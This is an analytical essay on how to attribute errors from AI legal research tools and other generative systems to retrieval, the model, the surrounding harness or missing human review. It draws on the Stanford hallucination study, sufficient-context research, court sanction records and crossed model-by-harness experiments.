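In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) give an early catalogue of what goes wrong. They built a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students, and a system that answered 1,000 biomedical questions. The table applies their findings to the lawyer's question. The row on splitting comes from their discussion of design choices, and the other rows cover the seven failure points, with four in the last row.

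| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | No document answers the question | An invented deadline instead of "I don't know" |
| Splitting | The rule and its exception end up in separate passages | The rule without the exception |
| Picking the closest passages | The right passage ranks just below the cut-off | A deadline from a similar but wrong source |
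| Filling the prompt | The software finds the right passage but leaves it out | The same as if the search had missed it |
| Answering | The model overlooks the deadline, ignores the requested format, gives too much or too little detail, or omits part of the answer | A wrong or incomplete answer next to a good citation |

Barnett and colleagues' list shows where to look for failures, but they don't report how often each one occurred. Failures at different steps can look identical to the lawyer. A wrong deadline could result from any failure in the table, but only the last row describes the model making a mistake after it received the right text.

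The third step is especially hard in law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that most retrieval systems measure relevance by the similarity of texts, but a legal text can closely match a question and still come from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, one tool they tested answered from a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording.

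### Three commercial tools and GPT-4

Magesh and colleagues tested three products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, searches the company's full collection of cases and statutes. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, does the same with Westlaw's collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practical guides written by the company's in-house lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 the same questions through its API, without retrieval.

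The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that had changed or that differed between jurisdictions, 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

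The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support the claim. This definition is broader than the everyday one, which usually covers only invented material. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader, who saw only the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of 48 sampled answers.

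| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The ranking changes in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI overall, but mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. When it did give one, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw's tool.

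GPT-4, which had no retrieval, hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so its rate was above 33%. The shared retrieval design therefore can't be the only cause of hallucinations. Retrieval also doesn't eliminate them, because all three products still hallucinated.

Westlaw's tool offers the closest comparison with GPT-4 because it also appears to run on that model. But the two differ in more than retrieval. Thomson Reuters doesn't publish its prompts, and the researchers told GPT-4 "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". They wanted concrete answers with citations, but the instruction may also have discouraged GPT-4 from declining questions it couldn't answer. Westlaw's tool answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy. Its lower overall hallucination rate may therefore be due as much to declining more often as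 to having better sources.

Comparing the vendors with each other is harder still, because their document collections, prompts and search methods all differ and the vendors disclose little about them. The study can show that Lexis+ AI gave better answers than Westlaw's tool, but not which of those differences was responsible.

Answer length may explain part of the gap. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. If errors were spread evenly through the text, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 21% to about 31%, as a rough estimate, if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. That is still well below Westlaw's 44%.

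### Equal retrieval errors, unequal reasoning errors

All three products show users which documents they retrieved. The researchers compared these documents with the written answers to find what had contributed to each hallucination. The preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), gives each cause as a share of a product's hallucinations, and one hallucination can have several causes. Multiplying those shares by the product's hallucination rate gives the approximate share of all 202 questions on which each cause contributed to a hallucination.

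| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval missed the best sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| The model misread or misused the source | 5% | 20% | 8% |

The products had similar rates of poor retrieval, as we would expect if their shared design had a weakness. But the similarity may be a coincidence, because each rate represents only about 12 to 16 answers. The products differed much more in reasoning errors, which account for nearly all of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. In one case, an answer from Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised the intellectual property rights of players in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

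The researchers could not see which parts of each document Westlaw's model received, so these errors may not come from a defect in the model. If the software passed on only an excerpt, the model might have misread it because the necessary context was missing.

One recurring fault in Westlaw's tool probably came from the software around the model. The tool often repeated a claim from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer, and leaves out any case that Westlaw's own database flags as bad law. If so, the software had the information needed to catch the error but used it only to remove the citation, leaving the claim in place. A better model might make fewer such claims, but the software would still omit the source of any that remained.

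### The vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for primary law research, "which is not its intended use", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company said Westlaw's tool was the right one for that work. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the researchers for quoting Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as saying that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", when he had said it about the Westlaw tool, which they hadn't tested.

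Both objections were fair, and the limited document collection explains why Ask Practical Law AI failed to fully answer so many questions. But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It granted access after the first version of the study appeared, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which the company had called unsuitable.

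Thomson Reuters then said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Stanford's strict treatment of incomplete answers explains at most part of the difference from its 42% figure. If every incomplete answer had counted as accurate, the Westlaw tool would have reached only 67%. The rest would have to come from easier questions or more lenient grading. Either is possible, since Stanford's questions were deliberately hard and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask, but outsiders can't check its figure without the questions and grades.

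The vendors also defined the problem more narrowly. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations, meaning in practice that each link led to a real document. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) proposes the clearer term "errors", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications.

LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the tests, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to what either company sells now. The researchers had already seen answers change during the study, especially those of Lexis+ AI. They couldn't tell whether the underlying model had changed or the vendor had altered the software around it.

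*VLAIR* (October 2025), a later comparison by the testing company Vals AI, tested ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions and compared them with lawyers. All four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's press release reports 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers.

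The 42% and 80% scores come from different questions and products, so the increase doesn't show that the same kind of product improved. The definitions of accuracy also differed. The Stanford researchers required a supporting citation, while Vals AI requires a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the Vals AI evaluation. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor results have more reason to withhold them, so the published scores may overstate the industry's performance.

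ChatGPT can search the web, so Vals AI may have compared four products with retrieval. The near tie with ChatGPT could have arisen because all four used retrieval, or because specialised retrieval matters little and the results depend mostly on the model. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to run one model with each product's retrieval system.

### Checking whether the text could answer the question

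*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more precise method. The analyst first divides questions by whether they have sufficient context, meaning that the retrieved text allows a plausible answer. The analyst can judge this without knowing the correct answer, and then counts correct answers, refusals and errors separately in each group.

Relevant text isn't always sufficient to answer a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory, while a passage that says the room was at CERN is sufficient.

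For the study, people labelled whether the retrieved text was sufficient for each of 115 difficult questions, and it was for 63 of them. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given written instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, which makes automatic labelling practical for larger sets. The table shows how five 2024 models performed on the human-labelled questions.

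| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Declined, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model made some errors even with sufficient text, so better retrieval alone would not prevent them all. Every model did worse with insufficient text, though for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because all five received the same text, the differences in their results come from the models.

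Which model is better depends on the quality of the retrieval. Claude made fewer errors than GPT-4o when the retrieved text was sufficient and more when it wasn't. If these rates held generally, Claude would make fewer errors in products that retrieve sufficient text for more than about 69% of questions, and GPT-4o would make fewer in the rest. Two companies could therefore test both models in their own products and correctly reach opposite conclusions. The exact threshold is uncertain because Claude's 3.2% error rate is based on only two wrong answers.

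### Two tools with the same error rate

In an invented example, tools A and B each answer 100 legal questions and get 20 wrong. A customer would consider them equally bad.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with sufficient text | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers among them | 2 (4%) | 18 (20%) |
| Questions with insufficient text | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers among them | 18 (36%) | 2 (20%) |
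| Total wrong | 20 | 20 |

Tool A's retrieval fails half the time, but its model rarely makes mistakes when the retrieved text is good. If A adopted B's retrieval, it would make about seven errors per 100 questions (4% of the 90 with good text plus 36% of the 10 with bad text). Tool B's retrieval is already good, but its model is wrong 20% of the time whatever text it receives, so even perfect retrieval would leave B with 20 errors per 100 questions.

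This calculation assumes that a model's error rate in each group stays the same when the retrieval changes. It might not, because the questions where A's retrieval fails could be harder in other ways. The vendor can check by adding the right passage by hand to some of the questions that had insufficient text and running them again.

If both vendors used the same model, it would be making errors on 4% of questions with sufficient text in one product and 20% in the other. That gap would suggest a cause other than a model defect, even though the 20% error rate that both vendors' customers see would look like strong evidence of one. The vendors would then need to look for another difference, such as their prompts or the order of the passages.

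### When the text is inadequate and the model answers anyway

The 18 errors that tool A makes with insufficient text are the hardest to assign to either retrieval or the model, because they come from an interaction between the two. Fixing either one would prevent most of them. With sufficient text, the model would have made about two errors on those 50 questions instead of 18. It could also have avoided all 18 by declining to answer.

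The simplest way to find evidence favoring one explanation over the other is to give the same inadequate passages to other models. Of the 52 questions with insufficient text in the study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 21 wrong and GPT-4o got eight wrong. For a product that runs on Gemini, that is evidence against the model, since another model did much better with the same text. But GPT-4o's eight errors show that it needed better retrieval too.

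Removing the passages tests whether they prompted the error. If a model declines to answer without documents but answers wrongly when given an inadequate passage, it has probably treated the passage as better evidence than it was. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. The increase probably overstates the effect of the text, because the second figure covers only questions on which retrieval had failed, and those may be harder. Running the same questions both ways would remove that problem.

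The search is at fault if the right document was in the collection but ranked too low. If the document was missing, no search could have found it, and the product should have declined to answer. If the product answered anyway, the analyst should check the system prompt for an instruction to always answer before blaming the model.

Refusing every question with insufficient text would prevent the errors but also lose some correct answers, which weakens the case against the model. Models can sometimes answer these questions correctly because they learned the missing fact in training or can guess between two options. GPT-4o did so on 23.1% of the insufficient questions in the table, and on larger public question sets the strongest models were correct 35% to 62% of the time. Refusing makes more sense in a legal tool than in a quiz app, because a wrong deadline can lose a client the case.

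Joren and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples in which the answer was "I don't know". On one question set, this made matters worse. The share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The second remedy didn't change the model. It used a separate program that combined the model's stated confidence with a judgment of whether the text was sufficient, then decided whether to show the answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those shown by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. A deployer can add such a check to its harness, which may be the easiest place to fix the problem even if the cause is the model's tendency to answer.

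Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* has since described a third approach, in which the product searches repeatedly until it has sufficient context. For example, if the first search about a project finds only its server's identification number, a second search can use that number to find the server's specifications. Repeated searching can find information that the first search missed, but only if that information is in the collection.

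Legal tools need one more check, because a retrieved passage can be sufficient under this definition and still be wrong. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it relied on the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The method would count a passage stating the old test as sufficient because it allows a plausible answer, so the error would appear to be the model's. But if nothing in the passage indicated that *Casey* had been overruled, the error came from retrieval and the model repeated it. The analyst therefore has to check whether each passage still stated the law on the day of the question and, if not, whether the model received any warning that the passage was out of date.

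## Court filings and articles that nobody checked

A lawyer who gets a false answer from a research tool can look up the cited case before relying on it. If nobody does, the invented case can end up in a court filing. Judges have written about many such filings, sometimes in enough detail to show which tool the filer used and who could have stopped the error.

### The record of invented citations

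Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts.

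Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. The entries are therefore decisions about filings, and many record only a warning.

Earlier in 2026, the database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The US count is higher partly because US court information is easier to obtain. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

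Most of the filers are not lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, analysed the database on October 12 and found 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms have fewer people to check a draft, but they also make up much of the American legal profession, so this figure doesn't establish that they check less often than large firms.

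Vaquill also counted the tools recorded in the 587 entries that involve lawyers. Some entries name more than one tool.

| Tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or a GPT model | About 57 |
| A product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis | Roughly 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |
| None named (AI use implied, or tool unidentified) | 466 |

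ChatGPT comes first, but it may also be the tool that filers use most, and without figures on use, readers can't use the table to rank the tools by reliability. Some products also share a model. Westlaw's research tool, for example, appeared to run on GPT-4 when the Stanford researchers tested it. For one Colorado case, *Coomer v. Lindell*, Charlotin lists seven AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each from a different developer.

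A defect found only in OpenAI's models therefore can't explain the whole record. In the two-by-two table, F now stands for filing without an adequate check, and the record contains failures on several models with F. A weakness common to all language models would fit the record as well as F does. The record lacks the table's other column, filings that somebody checked properly, because judges had no failures in them to write about.

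### Two decisions that trace the error

In *Garner v. Kadince*, decided in May 2025, the Utah Court of Appeals considered a petition that cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that existed only in ChatGPT's output. According to Charlotin's summary of the decision, an unlicensed law clerk at the firm had used ChatGPT, and neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before filing it. They told the court they hadn't known that anyone had used AI. The firm had no AI policy at the time and adopted one afterwards. The court ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's fees, refund their client and give $1,000 to charity. It warned that Utah's courts can't verify every citation and have to be able to trust lawyers to do so.

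Two days earlier, a federal judge in Florida had sanctioned two lawyers in *Versant Funding v. Teras Breakbulk*. The first, who had never used AI for legal work, drafted a response with a tool that the summary doesn't identify. He failed to verify a citation that turned out to be fictitious. The second was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court where the case is heard, who signed and filed the response without checking it. The judge fined the first lawyer $1,000 and the second $500.

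More than one person handled each filing, yet nobody looked up the invented case. The judges could establish this without knowing why the model had invented it, and in the Florida case apparently without naming the model.

### One reading list in two newspapers

In May 2025, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement called "Heat Index". Its reading list recommended 15 books by real authors, but only five existed, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. One of the invented books was *Nightshade Market*, a novel attributed to Min Jin Lee and set in Seoul's underground economy.

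Two newspapers in different cities published a summer reading list with the same ten invented books because both got it from the same syndicate. Bauder (2025) explains in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that the list came in a supplement from King Features, which supplies newspapers with comics and columns. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for the list without checking what it produced. A reader who knew only that the mistakes matched might have wrongly concluded that both newsrooms used the same model and that it reliably invented the same books.

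The two papers therefore count as one failure of one writer's research, and would even if more newspapers had run the supplement. King Features told the Associated Press that only these two had used it, although PEN America reports the syndicate as saying that it ran in a "handful" of others. The identical wording also suggests a single source, since two writers questioning a chatbot separately would be very unlikely to get the same ten false titles with the same descriptions.

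The writer, the syndicate and the newspapers could each have caught the error. King Features had a strict policy against AI-written material, but Buscaglia hadn't disclosed using AI, and it was unclear who at the syndicate was responsible for editing his work. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the *Sun-Times*' owner said nobody there had reviewed the supplement. The owner had assumed that a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. The *Inquirer*'s newsroom had no part in the supplement either.

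The *Sun-Times* now requires a standards team and newsroom editors to review licensed content before it runs, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. That review would probably have stopped the list whichever model produced it, because a search for the titles would have exposed the fabrication.

### From model errors to published errors

Two separate events have to occur before the public sees an AI error of this kind. The model produces it, and then everyone who could stop it lets it through. A simple formula keeps them apart:

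published failure rate = model error rate × (1 − share caught by review)

Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time.

| Share caught by review | Published failure rate | Published errors per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% × 1 = 2% | 200 |
| 50% | 2% × 0.5 = 1% | 100 |
| 95% | 2% × 0.05 = 0.1% | 10 |

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. In a real product, the first number should also include faults from retrieval and the rest of the harness, because the reviewer sees only the final output.

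Without review, the last factor is 1 and the published failure rate equals the model's error rate. Three companies with similar products that ask this model the same kind of question would then all publish errors about 2% of the time. If instead one had no review, another caught half of the errors and the third caught 95%, their rates would be about 2%, 1% and 0.1%, and an outsider would have little reason to suspect a common cause.

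Without review, companies are also more likely to publish the same errors. Suppose the model generates the same false fee whenever a customer asks about a certain type of account. With no review, all three companies publish it. If each has a reviewer who independently catches 95% of errors, the chance that all three publish it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If the reviewers catch half, the chance is 1 in 8. These figures are too low if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, because the reviewers will then tend to miss the same ones.

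Review can also hide a bad model. If a product's model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 95% of the errors, the product publishes errors 0.5% of the time. The unreviewed product, whose model is wrong 2% of the time, publishes errors four times as often, so customers comparing the two products would blame the better model.

### How much reviewers catch

The 95% in these examples is an assumption. Court decisions can't supply the real figure because they record the errors that lawyers missed but not the ones they caught. They do contain some evidence of why reviews fail. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much.

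In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a lawyer used Claude to write a motion, and his law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it because he believed it was accurate. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotes that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The clerk's check had worked, and it had given the lawyer good reason to distrust the next draft. The Straits Times reports a fine of $1,000 and a compulsory course on using AI.

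Other lawyers had more encouragement to trust their tools. In *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, a lawyer who had filed an invented citation told a California court that LexisNexis marketed Lexis+ AI as providing "hallucination-free legal citations". Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers in the cases she examined hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong, and argues that vendors have a duty not to oversell their products.

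How much a reviewer catches also depends on how they check. Charlotin told AFP, the news agency behind the Straits Times report, that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up. A lawyer who only reads a brief for sense could therefore miss every well-made fake, but searching for each case should expose nearly all of them. That search isn't enough to catch false quotes, though. For *USA v. Burke*, a Florida case in which the lawyer had used GPT-4.5 and Westlaw's AI tools, the database lists 13 false quotes from case law and no invented cases, so checking that the cases existed would have caught none of the false quotes.

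Whether an answer misrepresents a real source can be a matter of judgment. The Stanford researchers' graders sometimes disagreed about the same answer, so careful reviewers would probably not all flag the same errors either.

Adding reviewers helps less if each relies on another to catch errors. If two people each independently caught half of all errors, only a quarter would get through. The Florida local counsel and the *Sun-Times* were nominally extra layers of review, but they caught nothing because they assumed that someone earlier had done the checking. In a later case from Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock warned of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

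The same doubt arises outside legal work. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of patients who had died. The families allege that an algorithm wrongly denied care and that the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. The court has not settled which account is right. If appeals were the only working check, more than 99% of wrong denials would stand, so it matters a great deal how often the human reviewers overruled the algorithm.

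A more reliable model could even lead to more published errors if people check less carefully when they seldom see a mistake. As an invented example, suppose the model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 95% to 50%. The published error rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. The court record can't show whether lawyers have become less careful in this way.

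### What to repair and who was at fault

Charlotin comes close to saying that the model is the cause. He describes hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue" and largely credits better models and tools for a recent decline in cases, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. On this view, review can only catch false citations that the model has already produced, and if the model never invented cases, careless lawyers would do no harm of this kind.

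The decline fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Fines and publicity may have made filers more careful over the same months, and some firms, including the one in *Garner*, adopted new rules after being caught. The database also keeps growing as people find older decisions, so the latest quarters may be less complete than earlier ones.

In her apology, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the *Sun-Times*' owner, accepted that AI had played a part but stressed that it "didn’t submit the stories" or print them: "People did." Her argument is stronger when everyone involved knows that models sometimes invent things, because the failure is then that someone skipped a check they should have made. Edwards reasoned similarly when he wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". The argument is weaker when applied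 to a lawyer in early 2023, or to one whose vendor had promised that the citations were safe.

Both sides can cite the formula, because reducing either factor to zero eliminates the published errors. They disagree mainly because they are answering different questions. People who call the model the cause are usually asking what to repair so that the false statement doesn't arise again, while those who call the missing check the cause are usually asking who was at fault. A lawyer can deserve the fine even if the model also needs fixing.

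Judges mostly have to decide who was at fault. Nearly four in five of the lawyer entries name no tool, perhaps because judges can fine a lawyer but can't retrain a model. Blaming the software rarely helps in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, presents Adam Feldman's study of 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Feldman found that serious consequences were substantially more common when lawyers shifted blame, misled the court or repeated the misconduct. He warns against assigning responsibility mainly to a subordinate, a vendor or a software product. His results show how courts treat lawyers but give little information about what caused the errors.

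People without a lawyer can be at fault for a false citation even when someone else is better placed to prevent it. An Israeli court held in *Ehrlich v. Israel National Academy of Sciences* that they have the same duty as everyone else to make sure the precedents they cite exist, so the fault is theirs. But Hicks notes that many of them turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they may not know how to check a precedent. A more accurate model, or a free tool that looks up citations automatically, would probably prevent more of their errors than a warning after the fact.

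### Why incident collections nearly always show missing review

Errors that reviewers catch seldom become public, so a collection of incidents will contain mostly unreviewed output, even if most companies review everything. Suppose all products have the same 2% error rate and give the same number of answers, and review catches 95% of errors.

| Products without review | Published errors that come from them |
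|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% |

In the first row, 100,000 answers would include 10,000 that nobody reviewed, with 200 errors, and 90,000 reviewed answers, of which 90 would still be wrong when published. The unreviewed answers therefore account for 200 of the 290 published errors, or 69%. If 90% of answers went unreviewed instead of 10%, that share would rise only to 99%. With a few dozen cases and uncertain records of who checked what, an analyst could hardly tell whether unreviewed answers were rare or common.

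The real difference would be even smaller, because a failed review can later look like no review. Few people would say that a lawyer who skimmed a brief and missed a fake case had checked it. If "missing review" includes every review that missed the error, then every published error involves missing review by definition.

Court cases can also go unrecorded for other reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many invented citations probably escape notice, that judges don't mention all those they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online. The database omits both the errors that nobody spots and those that a lawyer catches, so it can't show how often either occurs.

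The court record is good evidence that unchecked errors from several models reach judges, but it can't show how many lawyers file AI-assisted work without checking it. Estimating that number would take a sample of AI-assisted filings chosen regardless of whether they contained errors, along with their drafts. Feldman advises lawyers to preserve their prompts, outputs and drafts once a problem is discovered. If firms kept the same records for filings that caused no trouble, the corrections in the drafts would show how many errors reviewers had caught.

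## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

Court records fill only half of the two-by-two table. When the integration practice is a harness, though, researchers can fill every cell by running each model in each harness on the same tasks. Several teams published crossed tests like this in 2026.

### How a crossed test divides up the scores

A crossed test gives every pairing of a model and a harness a score, or several scores if the researchers repeat the runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divide each score into five parts:

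score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

- The overall mean is the average of all the scores in the test.
- The model effect is the model's average across all harnesses, minus the overall mean.
- The harness effect is the harness's average across all models, minus the overall mean.
- The interaction is the pair's average score minus what the first three parts predict for it.
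- Run-to-run noise is the difference between a single run and the pair's average, because the same pair can score differently each time.

Suppose the overall mean is 50, model M averages 60 and harness H averages 45. The model effect is +10 and the harness effect is −5, so M in H should average 55. If the pair averages 40 instead, the interaction is −15, and a run that scores 42 has noise of +2.

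The model effects add up to zero, since some models are above the overall mean and others below it, so researchers square the effects before adding them to measure how much the models differ. They do the same with the other parts. If every model has run equally often in every harness, the four sums of squares add up to the total variation in the scores, and researchers can state each as a percentage of that total.

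Wang and colleagues define the "harness share" as the harness effects plus the interaction between model and harness, divided by the total variation. This definition favors the harness, because the interaction depends just as much on the model, and a "model share" defined the same way would count it a second time.

The balanced design removes the confounding that makes real products hard to compare, because each harness is equally common with every model. But it doesn't show which part of a harness made the difference. Two harnesses usually differ in their prompts, memory and stopping rules, so swapping one for the other changes all of these at once.

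### Four models in four harnesses

*When Agents Fail* (Shao Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models from different developers in each of four harnesses. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The harnesses were OpenCode, Pi CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and DeepAgents, which comes from the makers of LangChain. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task four times. The tasks came from six benchmarks, ranging from software repair to simulated office work, but DeepSeek attempted only four of the benchmarks because it can't process images.

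The researchers gave all the harnesses the same tasks, tool permissions and limits, but kept each one's own prompts, memory handling and stopping rules. They collected 52,168 trajectories, each a record of one attempt. Some came from two additional systems, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness. Both did well, but each model ran in only one harness, so their scores can't show how much of their performance was due to the model.

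SWE-bench-45 is a benchmark of 45 real software problems that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour to fix. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 33.8 |
| MiniMax | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 44.2 |
| Kimi | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 | 29.3 |
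| Qwen | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Harness's average | 23.2 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 26.0 | 32.4 |

Which model is best depends on the harness. In OpenCode, MiniMax solves almost twice as many problems as DeepSeek, but in Codex CLI it solves fewer than DeepSeek. Kimi is second in OpenCode and last in Codex CLI. If several companies built coding assistants from Kimi and Codex CLI, their customers would have good reason to call Kimi a poor model, but customers of companies that combined Kimi with OpenCode would disagree.

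### The decomposition step by step

Shao Zhang and colleagues published the shares for only one of their benchmarks, which was not SWE-bench-45. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies the formula to the SWE-bench-45 averages before rounding to one decimal place.

1. The overall mean of the 16 scores is 32.4.
2. The model effects are +1.4 for DeepSeek, +11.8 for MiniMax, −3.1 for Kimi and −10.1 for Qwen. Each applies to four scores, so their squares are added up and multiplied by four, which gives 1,014.
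3. The harness effects are −9.2 for DeepAgents, +9.2 for OpenCode, +6.4 for Pi CLI and −6.4 for Codex CLI. The same procedure gives 999.
4. Subtracting the overall mean from each of the 16 scores, squaring the differences and adding them gives the total variation, 2,969.
5. The remainder is 2,969 − 1,014 − 999 = 956. It contains the interaction and the noise, which averages alone can't separate.

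Dividing by 2,969 gives about 34% for the model, 34% for the harness and 32% for the interaction combined with noise. Wang and colleagues' definition includes the interaction in the harness share, which would raise it to about 66%. The model share would also be about 66% if it included the interaction.

Kimi paired with Codex CLI illustrates the last third. Both are slightly below average, and their separate effects predict a score of 32.4 − 3.1 − 6.4 = 22.9. The pair scored 10.6, about 12 points lower.

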